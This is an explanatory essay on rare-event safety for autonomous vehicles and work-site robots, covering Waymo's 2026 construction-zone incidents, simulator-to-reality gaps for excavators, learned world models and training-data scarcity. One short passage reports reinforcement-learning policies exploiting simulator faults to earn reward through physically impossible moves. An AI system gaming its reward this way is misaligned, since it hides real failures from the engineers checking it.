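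Operating experience can also become outdated. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wrote on a mailing list for safety specialists that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). On a building site, the work itself changes the surroundings every day.

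Ordinary features of a site, such as a water truck, low sun, a fresh trench or a visiting surveyor, also combine. Fifty such features form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, and a machine that handles each feature separately will usually handle them together, but a few change what the machine should do. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, attributes the failures of robots, drones and autonomous vessels to unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings.

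Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a self-driving car that is familiar with pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but not with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole at roadworks. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign around to "slow".

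Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything the training data covers too thinly, however common it may be in the world. One of Koopman's examples is high-visibility vests, which are common on building sites but an edge case for a system whose training avoided construction zones. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction.

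### The heavy-tail argument and the curse of rarity

Developers usually improved a self-driving car by driving it until it failed, fixing the cause and driving again. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that this might never be enough if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each type is rare but there are so many types that together they remain a serious risk. Each fix then removes a type of surprise that would hardly ever have recurred, so the total risk barely changes.

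In the later essay, Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly not include a grand prize, even though people buy tickets to win it. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and just as important. Koopman asks developers to catch enough edge cases that people would accept the remaining risk, rather than every edge case. For robotaxis, Koopman thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if anyone can reach it.

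Koopman's essay adds that a fix may not work, a problem the novelty formula leaves out. It cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, without success. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model goes from sensor data to driving decisions, because engineers have no obvious place to correct a recurring error. Koopman labels this speculation, but if it is right, a fleet could encounter a type of situation many times and still get it wrong.

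The engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named a related difficulty in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), published as a journal article in 2024. Driving involves a huge number of variables, and only a tiny share of their possible combinations are dangerous. Nearly all the data a car collects is therefore uneventful and teaches it little about danger. Liu and Feng considered this the root cause of the long-tail problem and noted that it also occurs in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

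In a follow-up from Feng's group, *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the probability of a dangerous event in the next moment. They found that existing methods either raised too many alarms or missed real dangers. It is hard to avoid both problems because dangerous moments are so rare. Suppose that one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a predictor recognises 99 percent of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. It will raise about a thousand false alarms for each true one, and an excavator that stopped for all of them would do little digging. Bai and colleagues propose training in stages, with dangerous moments making up a larger share of the data each time. This method still needs examples of dangerous moments, and work sites supply few recorded ones.

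Liu and Feng wrote in their 2022 paper that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's crash record now contradicts this for the places where its cars operate. A company can evidently become very good at ordinary driving without having dealt with every rare situation.

### Can a general model reason its way through?

The best reply to Koopman is that a machine need not have encountered a situation before to handle it. A human driver who has never seen a portable toilet lying across a haul road will still steer around it or call someone. General-purpose models are trained on enormous collections of text and images, which include a great deal about toilets, roads and trucks, so they might also be able to reason out a sensible action.

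If so, the novelty rate overstates the danger, because it must be multiplied by the share of new situations that the model gets wrong. On the thousand-type site after 10,000 hours, a model that handled 99 percent of new types correctly would mishandle one about every 2,700 machine-hours. That would be a large improvement, but a fleet of 100 machines would still mishandle one roughly every 27 hours of clock time. Whether that matters depends on whether the machine detects that it cannot handle the situation and stops.

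Some evidence from 2026 supports the reply. The language model in CORNAV recognised mislabelled danger zones from general rules and written notes, without having to learn from past accidents in those rooms. Waymo's mileage supports the reply indirectly. Over hundreds of millions of miles of city driving, its cars must have met a great many combinations of circumstances that no engineer had listed, and they got through nearly all of them without hurting anyone.

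Other evidence from the same year goes against the reply. In the pasted-image study, models failed to account for the distance between a worker and an excavator, two of the most common sights on a building site, and the reply depends on that kind of reasoning. The school-bus problem and Waymo's trouble with road works also show a capable system repeatedly getting familiar things wrong.

Koopman believes that machine learning "has no common sense" and is at best uneven at faking it. The CORNAV result suggests that the first claim is too strong, at least when someone has described the hazard in words, but the second fits the mixed evidence fairly well. Neither CORNAV nor the excavator study put a general model in charge of a heavy machine and tested it on types of situation that its developers had held back from training. A site manager would learn much more from such a test than from either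 result.

### Waymo's cars and the road works

Waymo's cars are among the most thoroughly tested robots in the world, yet in 2026 they repeatedly drove into active work sites. The company gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*). Its cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025.

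*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which records what Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator, lists the first cars to enter construction zones, all in Phoenix: one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs closing the freeway ramps and drove past them into the zones, which road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

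On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, but gave no breakdown between the two causes. Better cameras would not fix the second, because a car could detect every cone correctly and still drive between them if its planner rated the alternatives as more dangerous. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

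Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could send them new software without calling anyone in to a garage. It started installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The filing NHTSA received on 17 June only outlined the remedy, and an updated filing on 2 July gave the details.

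The new software was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. The fix relied partly on people, because Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made more remote human assistance available to cars that had already entered a zone.

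Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the July filing. Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July, so the June date may refer to driving without passengers and the late July date to driving with them.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

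California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and rides. The department's spokesperson called the cars' freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department cited the cars' repeated entry into zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present, and said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped it. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The department has set no timetable.

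Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued to test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. It said the entries on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes it calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The dates make it hard to call these incidents "isolated". Sixteen cars entered work zones in the cases described here, fifteen of them on three days. A confusing closure misleads only a few human drivers because they make different mistakes, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake there until someone intervenes. A power cut in San Francisco similarly left Waymo cars stopped at intersections. For a contractor with 30 identical excavators, one unfamiliar situation can lead to 30 incidents in a single morning.

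It is also debatable whether this situation was rare, since road works are common. Logged under a single heading for construction zones, the incidents would count as one type, seen 13 times by the end of May and apparently fixed in June. If they were grouped instead by what would have kept each vehicle out, the missed ramp signs in Phoenix would be a different type from the gaps between cones in the Bay Area. Neither Waymo nor the state has said publicly how the closure near Burlingame was laid out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the June software failed on an old type in November or encountered a new one. A failure on an old type would support Koopman's doubts about fixes, while a new type would be an example of the long tail.

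### A low crash rate and a freeway ban

Over the same period, Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. On its safety data site, Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 95 percent lower for crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93 percent lower for crashes that injured pedestrians.

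Independent researchers have found similar results with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After excluding minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police, the researchers found 68 percent fewer crashes than among human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

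This record and the ban are consistent, most obviously because the record counts crashes and nobody crashed in the work zones. A car that drives fast past a road crew and misses everyone doesn't add to the injury figures. Koopman insists that this is still a safety failure, since "getting lucky doesn't scale".

Averages also hide small groups of events. Waymo's figures imply about 182 crashes with injuries by the end of June. If all 13 entries from April and May had involved injuries, the total would have been 195, and the reported reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82 percent to 81. If all 13 had involved serious injuries, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have fallen from 95 percent to about 72, because that figure is based on only about three crashes. Even then, Waymo's cars would have looked far safer than human drivers.

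The human figures in the comparison also exclude freeways. They come from the kinds of surface street where Waymo operates, so they can't be used to judge the freeway driving that California banned. Even a freeway comparison would be of little use for assessing work zones unless it counted how often the cars encountered one. The risk to a road crew depends on what a car does each time it reaches a work zone, and Waymo's published mileage does not break that down.

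California was in effect asking whether the company had failed to remove a danger to a particular group of people. In a paper on what makes self-driving cars acceptably safe, Koopman and Widen argue that a lower average risk is necessary but not sufficient. They would also require, among other things, that a car not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. A safer trip for a Waymo passenger is of little benefit to a worker repairing the road.

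Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out to Sataua that many of the recorded miles come from earlier versions of the system, because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Reimer also objects to calling the service autonomous, because remote staff help cars that run into problems.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine on a work site. An excavator fleet might log 50,000 hours with hardly any injuries, but work nearly all of those hours in open ground and only 200 beside occupied trenches. Its low injury rate would be almost no evidence of its safety near trenches. A low accident rate is hard to prove even for a whole fleet, and there are always far fewer hours of data for any one dangerous task. Robotaxis also spend only a small part of their week in road works, whereas Bedrock's excavators spend all their working time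 on work sites. The excavators move slowly and can stop, though, which a car in a freeway lane often cannot do safely.

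## What simulation can and cannot teach a work-site robot

In a simulator, an untrained excavator can practise beside an occupied trench without endangering anyone. Developers can also run thousands of copies of the machine at once and repeat rare events as often as necessary. Several research groups have transferred control policies trained in simulators to full-size machines, but how well this works depends heavily on the task.

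### From a simulated rock to a real one

In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues at ETH Zurich taught a 12-ton excavator to pick up large rocks with an ordinary digging bucket. They began with a physics model that included the joints of the excavator's arm, 50 real rocks they had scanned in 3D, and a formula for the soil's resistance to the bucket, but left out the hydraulics.

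They then added simulated sensors. A virtual lidar above the cab sent out rays, and the policy received 20 of the points where these rays hit the target rock. The bucket could block the rays, as it would on a real machine. The policy also received the position, speed and load of each arm joint.

The next step was to define the reward, a score that training tries to increase. The policy got a few points for lining the bucket up with the rock, more for getting the rock inside, and by far the most for lifting it securely. It lost points for jerky or very fast movements. A new policy moves almost at random. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the policy after each batch of attempts so that the movements that scored well become more likely.

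The attempts got harder in five stages. At first the rock lay right in front of the bucket in soft soil, and the policy moved to the next stage once it had succeeded in more than 80 percent of its last 1,000 attempts. Training totaled about eight years of digging, or more than eight million attempts, since each could last at most 29 seconds.

Finally, the researchers ran the policy on the real excavator. A person started each attempt by marking a few pixels on the rock in a camera image, and software then tracked the rock. An operator with about 300 hours of excavator experience did the same tasks for comparison.

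| Rock and soil | Simulation | Real excavator | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, soft | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large, soft | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small, hard | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large, hard | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The policy made only ten real attempts in each row, so each rock changes that row's success rate by ten percentage points. Its 28 successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 55 to 82 percent. Chance could therefore explain the shortfall against the human operator, but not the fall from 94 percent. The large real rocks were also somewhat smaller than the large simulated ones, at about 0.7 metres across compared with 0.8 to 1 metre.

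The policy had little trouble with small rocks in hard soil in simulation, but they were its hardest case in reality, mainly because the bucket hid the rocks during the final approach and the tracking software lost them. The bucket could also hide a rock in the simulator, but the program always labelled the remaining points correctly.

### Fitting the simulator and varying it

Developers have two main ways to narrow the reality gap. One is system identification, which fits the simulator to a particular machine. Engineers give the real machine a series of commands and record how it moves. They run the same commands in the simulator and look for the values of the unknown parameters θ, such as masses, friction and valve delays, that make the two recordings most alike:

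best θ = the θ that minimises Σ (simulated motion at time t, given θ − measured motion at time t)²

Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, measured a five-tonne skid-steer loader, which steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. They then trained policies in simulation to swing the loader up onto its two front wheels and balance there, which few human operators can do. Training used arm angles of 29 to 31 degrees. The real loader succeeded in all 23 attempts with its arm at 28 or 31 degrees, but in 11 of 14 at 34 degrees, because a higher arm makes the machine harder to slow down at the top of the swing.

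A developer can also fit a neural network to measurements of the hydraulics and use it inside the simulator. *A General Approach for the Automation of Hydraulic Excavator Arms*, from ETH Zurich, reports that a controller trained in such a simulator followed a path more accurately than a commercial grading controller that experts must tune by hand.

The other method is domain randomisation. Developers train the policy in many slightly different simulators rather than looking for the single best one, hoping the real machine will fall within their range. Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, trained policies to dig obstacles out of the ground. They varied the soil's friction from 0.4 to 1, the weight of its particles from 10 to 30 kilograms, the camera's angle by up to 10 degrees either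 way, and the obstacles' shape and weight. On a real 12-ton excavator, these policies removed steel obstacles in more than 90 percent of trials. Policies trained without the variations relevant to the task succeeded in fewer than 20 percent.

Developers can also vary the delay between a command and the machine's response. Grütter's team used delays of up to 1.2 seconds. *Learning the Approach During the Short-loading Cycle Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an unexpected three-second lag in a real wheel loader's position sensor made the policy brake later than it had in simulation, so the loader overshot its target. For policies that rely on cameras, developers also vary lighting and surface textures.

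Aoshima and Servin (2023) warn in *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain* that adding the wrong kind or amount of variation can make a policy overcautious or the task too hard to learn.

### Why balance transfers better than digging

Walking is the best-known success of training in simulation. A legged robot consists mostly of rigid parts that its maker can weigh and measure. Each foot touches the ground briefly, and if the robot lands slightly wrong, the policy can correct the error on the next step. A loader that balances on two wheels has much the same advantages. Lorentz and colleagues trained one only on flat ground, yet it stayed upright while driving over bumps 75 centimetres high. A conventional controller that plans ahead with a mathematical model balanced just as well on flat ground but could not get the loader over the bumps.

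Mistakes do more harm in digging because each one changes the ground the robot has to dig next. After a badly placed first scoop, the policy may face a soil shape that was not in its training. Its cameras also cannot show how tightly the soil is packed around a rock.

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, divided the work along these lines on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator. A policy trained in simulation moved the bucket through the air, and a policy trained on demonstrations from the real machine did the digging. Together the two policies completed three runs of five scoops each without human intervention. The digging policy collected 6.5 kilograms per scoop, against 2.7 for a fixed, preprogrammed motion. The researchers did not set out to compare it with digging learned in simulation, so the results do not prove their judgement about what transfers from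 simulation.

Digging skills can still transfer from simulation to real machines. In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) used a small number of expert demonstrations to guide training in simulation, then successfully ran the resulting bucket-loading policy on a real wheel loader.

Wet soil, fresh concrete and cable are probably even harder to simulate. Water makes soil grains stick together, and the amount of water changes with the weather. Fresh concrete flows, then stiffens while the robot is working. A cable can bend into many shapes and may catch on something out of sight. The simulator has to calculate the material's changing shape as well as the robot's position, using material properties that are hard to measure and may change within an hour. Kadokawa and colleagues avoided this difficulty by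 using only rigid obstacles. They describe the realistic simulation of bending and breaking as an active research topic.

### Two models of soil

The cheaper way to simulate digging is the fundamental earthmoving equation, which A. R. Reece published in 1964. It gives the force F that a blade needs to cut through soil:

F = w · (γ·d²·N₁ + c·d·N₂ + a·d·N₃ + q·d·N₄)

Here w is the blade's width and d its depth. The soil weighs γ per unit volume, c is its cohesion (how strongly it holds together), a is how strongly it sticks to metal, and q is any load resting on the surface. The four N factors depend on the blade's angle and on friction within the soil and against the metal. Doubling the depth quadruples the part of the force due to the soil's weight and doubles the rest.

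A computer can evaluate this almost instantly, and a developer can switch from loose to hard ground by changing a few numbers. Grütter's team raised the cohesion from zero to 105,000 pascals. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024), also from ETH Zurich, describes a digging controller trained entirely in a simulator of this kind. On a real 12-ton excavator, the controller adapted to a wide range of soils, was competitive with a professional operator and helped dig a complete trench.

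But the equation treats soil as a uniform mass that the blade cuts steadily, so it cannot represent a rock gradually working loose or the side of a hole falling in. To simulate these events, developers use particle models, which calculate the collisions and friction between thousands of pieces of soil. Halving the size of the pieces multiplies their number by about eight and also requires shorter time steps.

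Aoshima and Servin compared full particle models with a reduced model that uses particles only near the bucket and calculates the forces on the machine as if the moving soil were one solid body.

| Soil model | Number of particles | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm particles throughout the pile | 450,000 | About 10,000 times slower than real time |
| 200 mm particles near the bucket only | Up to 480 | Real time |
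| 400 mm particles near the bucket only | Up to 55 | Five times faster than real time |
| Earthmoving equation, as used by Grütter and colleagues | None | Fast enough to train on thousands of copies at once |

At the speed in the top row, a ten-second scoop takes more than a day to simulate, which is too slow to train a policy on millions of scoops. Even with coarse cubes of soil about 20 centimetres across, one action in Kadokawa and colleagues' full simulation took about 20 times as long to compute as one without soil. They saved time by starting with obstacles on a bare surface and adding soil only as the policy improved. The policy passed 90 percent success within three days, while a conventional method had reached about 20 percent after a week.

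They also designed the task around what their simulator could do well. The policy looks at the ground only when the bucket is raised, partly because it is hard to simulate accurately how a half-hidden obstacle looks during digging. It then digs slowly, since it can't detect when an obstacle falls out of the bucket. It took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with about 100 for a licensed operator.

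### How far a simulated loader is from a real one

More detail does not necessarily make a simulator more accurate. Aoshima and Servin recorded a Komatsu operator filling the bucket of a 15-tonne wheel loader from a gravel pile, and chose three of the loadings to reproduce. They found the commands that best matched the operator's movements and ran them in eight simulators of varying detail. They then compared the simulated bucket path, machine speed, forces, load weight and work done with the real measurements.

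On average, the simulations were off by about 10 percent. The errors were larger for the weight of the load (12 percent for the reduced models and 15 percent for the full particle models) and for the work done (21 and 17 percent). The finest particle model was no more accurate than the reduced model that ran in real time. Aoshima and Servin therefore suspect that most of the remaining error comes from simplified physics, and they recommend improving the model of the engine and hydraulics before making the soil model finer.

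The 10 percent figure probably makes the simulation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Aoshima and Servin had adjusted several friction and stiffness values to fit the same field tests, so errors could be larger on a new pile. They used one kind of gravel and expect a wider gap for sticky soil and coarse broken rock. Both also have a commercial interest in simulation, as Aoshima works for Komatsu and Servin works for Algoryx, which makes the physics software they used.

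They could not return to the field to measure how much such a gap would reduce an automatic controller's performance. Instead, they tuned a bucket-filling controller in the real-time simulator and moved it to the most detailed one, where its productivity was only 2 percent below the best available. In ten further comparisons with a coarser particle model, the average loss was 5 percent. These results are encouraging for gravel, but both simulators use the same simplified loader, so the test could not reveal errors in how the engine or hydraulics are modeled.

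### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can be wrong about a situation it contains, as when it makes hard soil too easy to dig. It can also omit a situation because nobody thought to include it. Developers can measure inaccuracy by repeating a simulated task on the real machine. They have no equivalent test for omissions, because they do not know what to repeat. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

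real failure rate = (1 − u) · (f + g) + u · n

Suppose that a policy fails in 0.1 percent of simulated tasks, that the simulator's inaccuracy adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, and that 1 percent of real tasks involve something the simulator omits, which the policy gets wrong half the time. The policy will then fail in about 2.6 percent of real tasks. Another million simulated attempts would make the 0.1 percent figure more exact but would not affect the other 2.5 points. Real trials can show the effect of inaccuracy, and an intervention log can give a rough idea of how often real tasks involve something the simulator omits, based on how often it records new situations.

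Simulation is a very good place to teach a robot about a rare event, once somebody has thought of it. *ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) used hidden, immovable obstacles in simulated soil to stand for rocks and pipes. Whenever the bucket got stuck, a human operator took over and showed how to open it and pull back. The team collected 2,000 of these recoveries in about three hours, with no risk to a real machine. When the real excavator later struck a buried rock, the policy detected the stall from the loads on the arm and withdrew safely.

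That response is right for a rock but would come too late for a gas pipe. The simulator's obstacles could stop a bucket but couldn't leak, so the policy had learned to treat hitting something hard as a problem it could back out of.

The rest of the ExT results suggest that movement through air transfers well. The arm's average distance from its target was 0.8 centimetres in simulation and 2.2 centimetres on the real machine. The policy completed six cycles of digging, dumping and moving, although its digging points were off by an average of 10.7 centimetres. In further simulations, its success rate fell when the soil properties were outside the training range. More training restored it, but someone has to notice that the soil is different and enter its properties into the simulator.

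### Can learned world models fill the gaps?

A learned world model is a neural network trained on video of robots at work. It takes the current picture and a robot's next action and generates the video that should follow. It can learn the appearance of anything the cameras recorded often enough, so nobody has to write equations for dust or splashing mud. In principle this eases the problem of omission, because engineers no longer have to list everything the simulator should contain.

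So far, researchers have mostly tested whether world models can predict how well a policy will do. The usual measure is the correlation between predicted and real success rates, which equals 1 when all the results lie on a rising straight line. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six general-purpose policies, each tested in 90 sessions. The world model received the first image and the policy's actions, and the language model GPT-5 judged whether the predicted video ended in success. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 in tasks that involve pushing and gripping. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports that the correlation for a model that predicts touch as well as images rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when the developers also trained it on the physical state of the scene.

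However, predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be far off. If three policies succeed in 30, 50 and 70 percent of real attempts and a model predicts 50, 70 and 90 percent, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high.

Simulation models often make tasks look easier than they are. Both models compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a robot completing a task after it had missed its grip. Extra training on the outcomes of alternative actions reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot. Invented successes are a serious fault in a tool for checking heavy machines because they hide the failures the check is meant to find.

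These studies also involve small objects such as blocks, bottles and bananas. Soil would be harder for a video model because pictures do not record how strongly the ground resists the bucket. None of the five studies reports testing whether a model correctly predicts a kind of event that was left out of its training videos, which is the experiment that would matter most for omissions. The review *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model that ranks familiar policies well may misrank a policy that gets into new states.

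World models therefore seem to change what a simulation omits more than they prevent omissions. A model trained on a thousand hours of earthmoving would probably include kinds of mud that no engineer has described, but those hours might not include a burst water main. A larger model trained on general video could perhaps generate one on request, but someone would still have to think to ask for it, and the result could look convincing and be wrong.

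### What a simulated pass is worth

Simulated tests are most useful for comparing versions of a policy and rejecting bad ones without field trials. They also allow tests that would be dangerous on a real machine. Kadokawa and colleagues ran their policies in a second simulator that modeled soil more accurately, partly to try obstacles too large or heavy for safe field trials. The policies succeeded more than 90 percent of the time both there and on the real excavator. But the simulated obstacles were logs and rocks, while the real ones were steel shapes, so one success rate cannot be used to confirm the other.

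The boulder results show that a good simulated score can mislead. With small rocks in hard ground, the success rate was 94 percent in simulation but only 50 percent in reality. Across the four combinations of rock and soil, the correlation between simulated and real success was only about 0.6, though four points are too few to give that number much weight.

A high score may even indicate a fault in the simulator. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a reward, including movements that real physics would not allow. Aoshima and Servin cite simulated robots that learned to slide along walls and take shortcuts through spaces that should have been impassable. Running the policy in a second simulator with different physics can expose some of these impossible movements, unless both simulators have the same error.

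*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) still calls tests on real hardware the gold standard, and such tests take time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine fails less than once in 100 attempts, a developer needs about 300 real attempts in a row without a failure. The excavator at ETH Zurich failed in 12 of 40 attempts to lift boulders.

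## Why training data from work sites is scarce

Developers of large language models could start from text that people had already written, but *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that robots have no equivalent stock of data. Training a robot requires recordings that pair sensor readings with the movements that followed, and hardly anyone made such recordings before there were robots to train. Work sites make the shortage worse because a recording from one site may be a poor guide to the next.

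### What each kind of recording contains

During teleoperation, a computer can record the camera images and the position of every joint. The policy then learns to predict the person's next movement, a method known as imitation learning. The robot is certain to be capable of the recorded movements because it has already made them. The main drawback is cost, since every hour of data requires a robot and a person, and as Brian Potter understands it, only a fraction of that data is useful. The person also usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

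Logs from ordinary machines are cheaper because the contractor is already paying someone to dig. The Komatsu bulldozer recordings were of this kind, as is much of an excavator company's field data. A modern machine can log lever positions, engine load and hydraulic pressure, which gives an indirect measure of force. It does not log what the operator was looking at, so the data may show the bucket stopping in mid-swing but not the surveyor who had just waved. Good operators also rarely get stuck, so their logs contain few examples of how to recover. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about human demonstrations in general, noting that people are so skilled with their hands that recordings of them cover only a small part of the range of possible actions.

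Video of people at work is the most plentiful source, but it doesn't record forces, and software has difficulty recovering exact three-dimensional movements from flat images. Video may be enough for some skills. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes to a named place, a skill that depends much more on seeing than on pressing or pulling.

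Wearable sensors fill some of the gaps. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Daniela Rus's laboratory records volunteers' gaze, joint movements and fingertip pressure while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. A plasterer could in principle wear the same equipment, though dust and wet plaster would be hard on it.

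| Source | What it records | What it usually lacks | What limits the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | Images, joint positions, motor commands | Movements guided by touch | One robot and one person for every hour |
| Machine with an operator in the cab | Levers, speed, engine load, hydraulic pressure | What the operator saw, and recoveries from mistakes | Many machines have few sensors |
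| Video of workers | Appearance and approximate posture | Force, touch, exact movement in three dimensions | Converting it into robot movements |
| Workers wearing sensors | Hand movements, sometimes pressure and gaze | The robot's own weight, strength and joint limits | Equipment and willing workers |
| Robot working by itself | Everything its sensors detect, including failures | Conditions in which it may not work | The robot must already be good enough to use |

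### What a demonstration costs on a building site

In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, measured what it takes to teleoperate a robot on an active construction site. They used a Unitree G1, a small humanoid with five-fingered hands. The operator sat at a workstation wearing a headset that showed the view from the robot's head and tracked the operator's hands. Foot pedals made the robot walk, turn and squat.

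In the first task, the robot had to pick up a misplaced trowel, carry it about four metres and put it in a bin. In the second, it had to pick up a paint roller and cover at least 90 percent of a sheet of paper. Two operators each tried each task ten times by teleoperation. They completed the carrying task in all 20 trials, taking 72 seconds on average, compared with four seconds by hand. They completed the painting task in 16 of 20 trials, taking 149 seconds on average, compared with 47 by hand. Most of the painting failures began with a poor grip on the roller. Teleoperation took about 18 times as long as working by hand for carrying and three times as long for painting.

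These samples are small, and even twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The times are still useful for estimating how many hours of robot operation somebody would have to pay for. At 72 seconds each, a thousand demonstrations of carrying a trowel would take 20 hours of continuous operation. A thousand successful paintings would take about 52 hours, assuming that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. These figures exclude the time needed to put the trowel back, recharge the robot and cool its motors, which overheated in long sessions.

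Ali Pour and colleagues suggest that each teleoperated task can produce both useful work and training data. An hour of teleoperated carrying achieves what a labourer could do in a little over three minutes, so the value of the data would have to cover nearly all of the operator's wage. With painting, the work itself would cover more of the wage. Practice would also help, since the operator who had used such headsets before was about a quarter faster at both tasks.

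The recordings included readings from touch sensors in the robot's hands, but the operators could not feel what the sensors detected. A policy trained on this data would learn from touch readings taken as the roller's handle began to slip, paired with the movements of an operator who did not yet know it was slipping. The researchers plan to add touch feedback for the operator.

### Learning from how workers move

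If people are 18 times faster without the robot, recording them directly is an appealing alternative. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (Liu and Liu, 2026) used recordings of people performing 30 actions, including carrying pipes, climbing stairs and pulling cable. Five people performed each action three times, producing about 150 minutes of recordings. One network estimates a person's joint positions from video and converts them into a pose that suits the G1's shorter limbs. A second network learns in simulation to follow a sequence of such poses without falling over.

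The researchers first tested eight of the actions in simulation, where the robot's joints were on average 82 millimetres from their target positions. A physical G1 then reproduced all eight. An average error of that size hardly matters when signalling to traffic with a flag, but it would be too large for laying bricks.

The "worker" demonstrations mentioned in the abstract came from five civil engineering students aged 19 to 25, in a room measuring 2.8 by 5 metres. They lifted and carried no more than two kilograms. A concrete block commonly weighs several times as much, and people stand differently under a heavier load. The system copied only posture and did not model tools or materials. For the concrete-block action, the physical robot adopted the carrying posture without a block because its three-fingered hand could not hold one securely. Liu and Liu acknowledge these limits and propose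 larger datasets from workers with different levels of experience. Their results show that a humanoid can learn the movements of carrying a block from video, but it would also need data on weight and grip to learn to carry one.

### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025, *Science Robotics*) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting as much robot data as the model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

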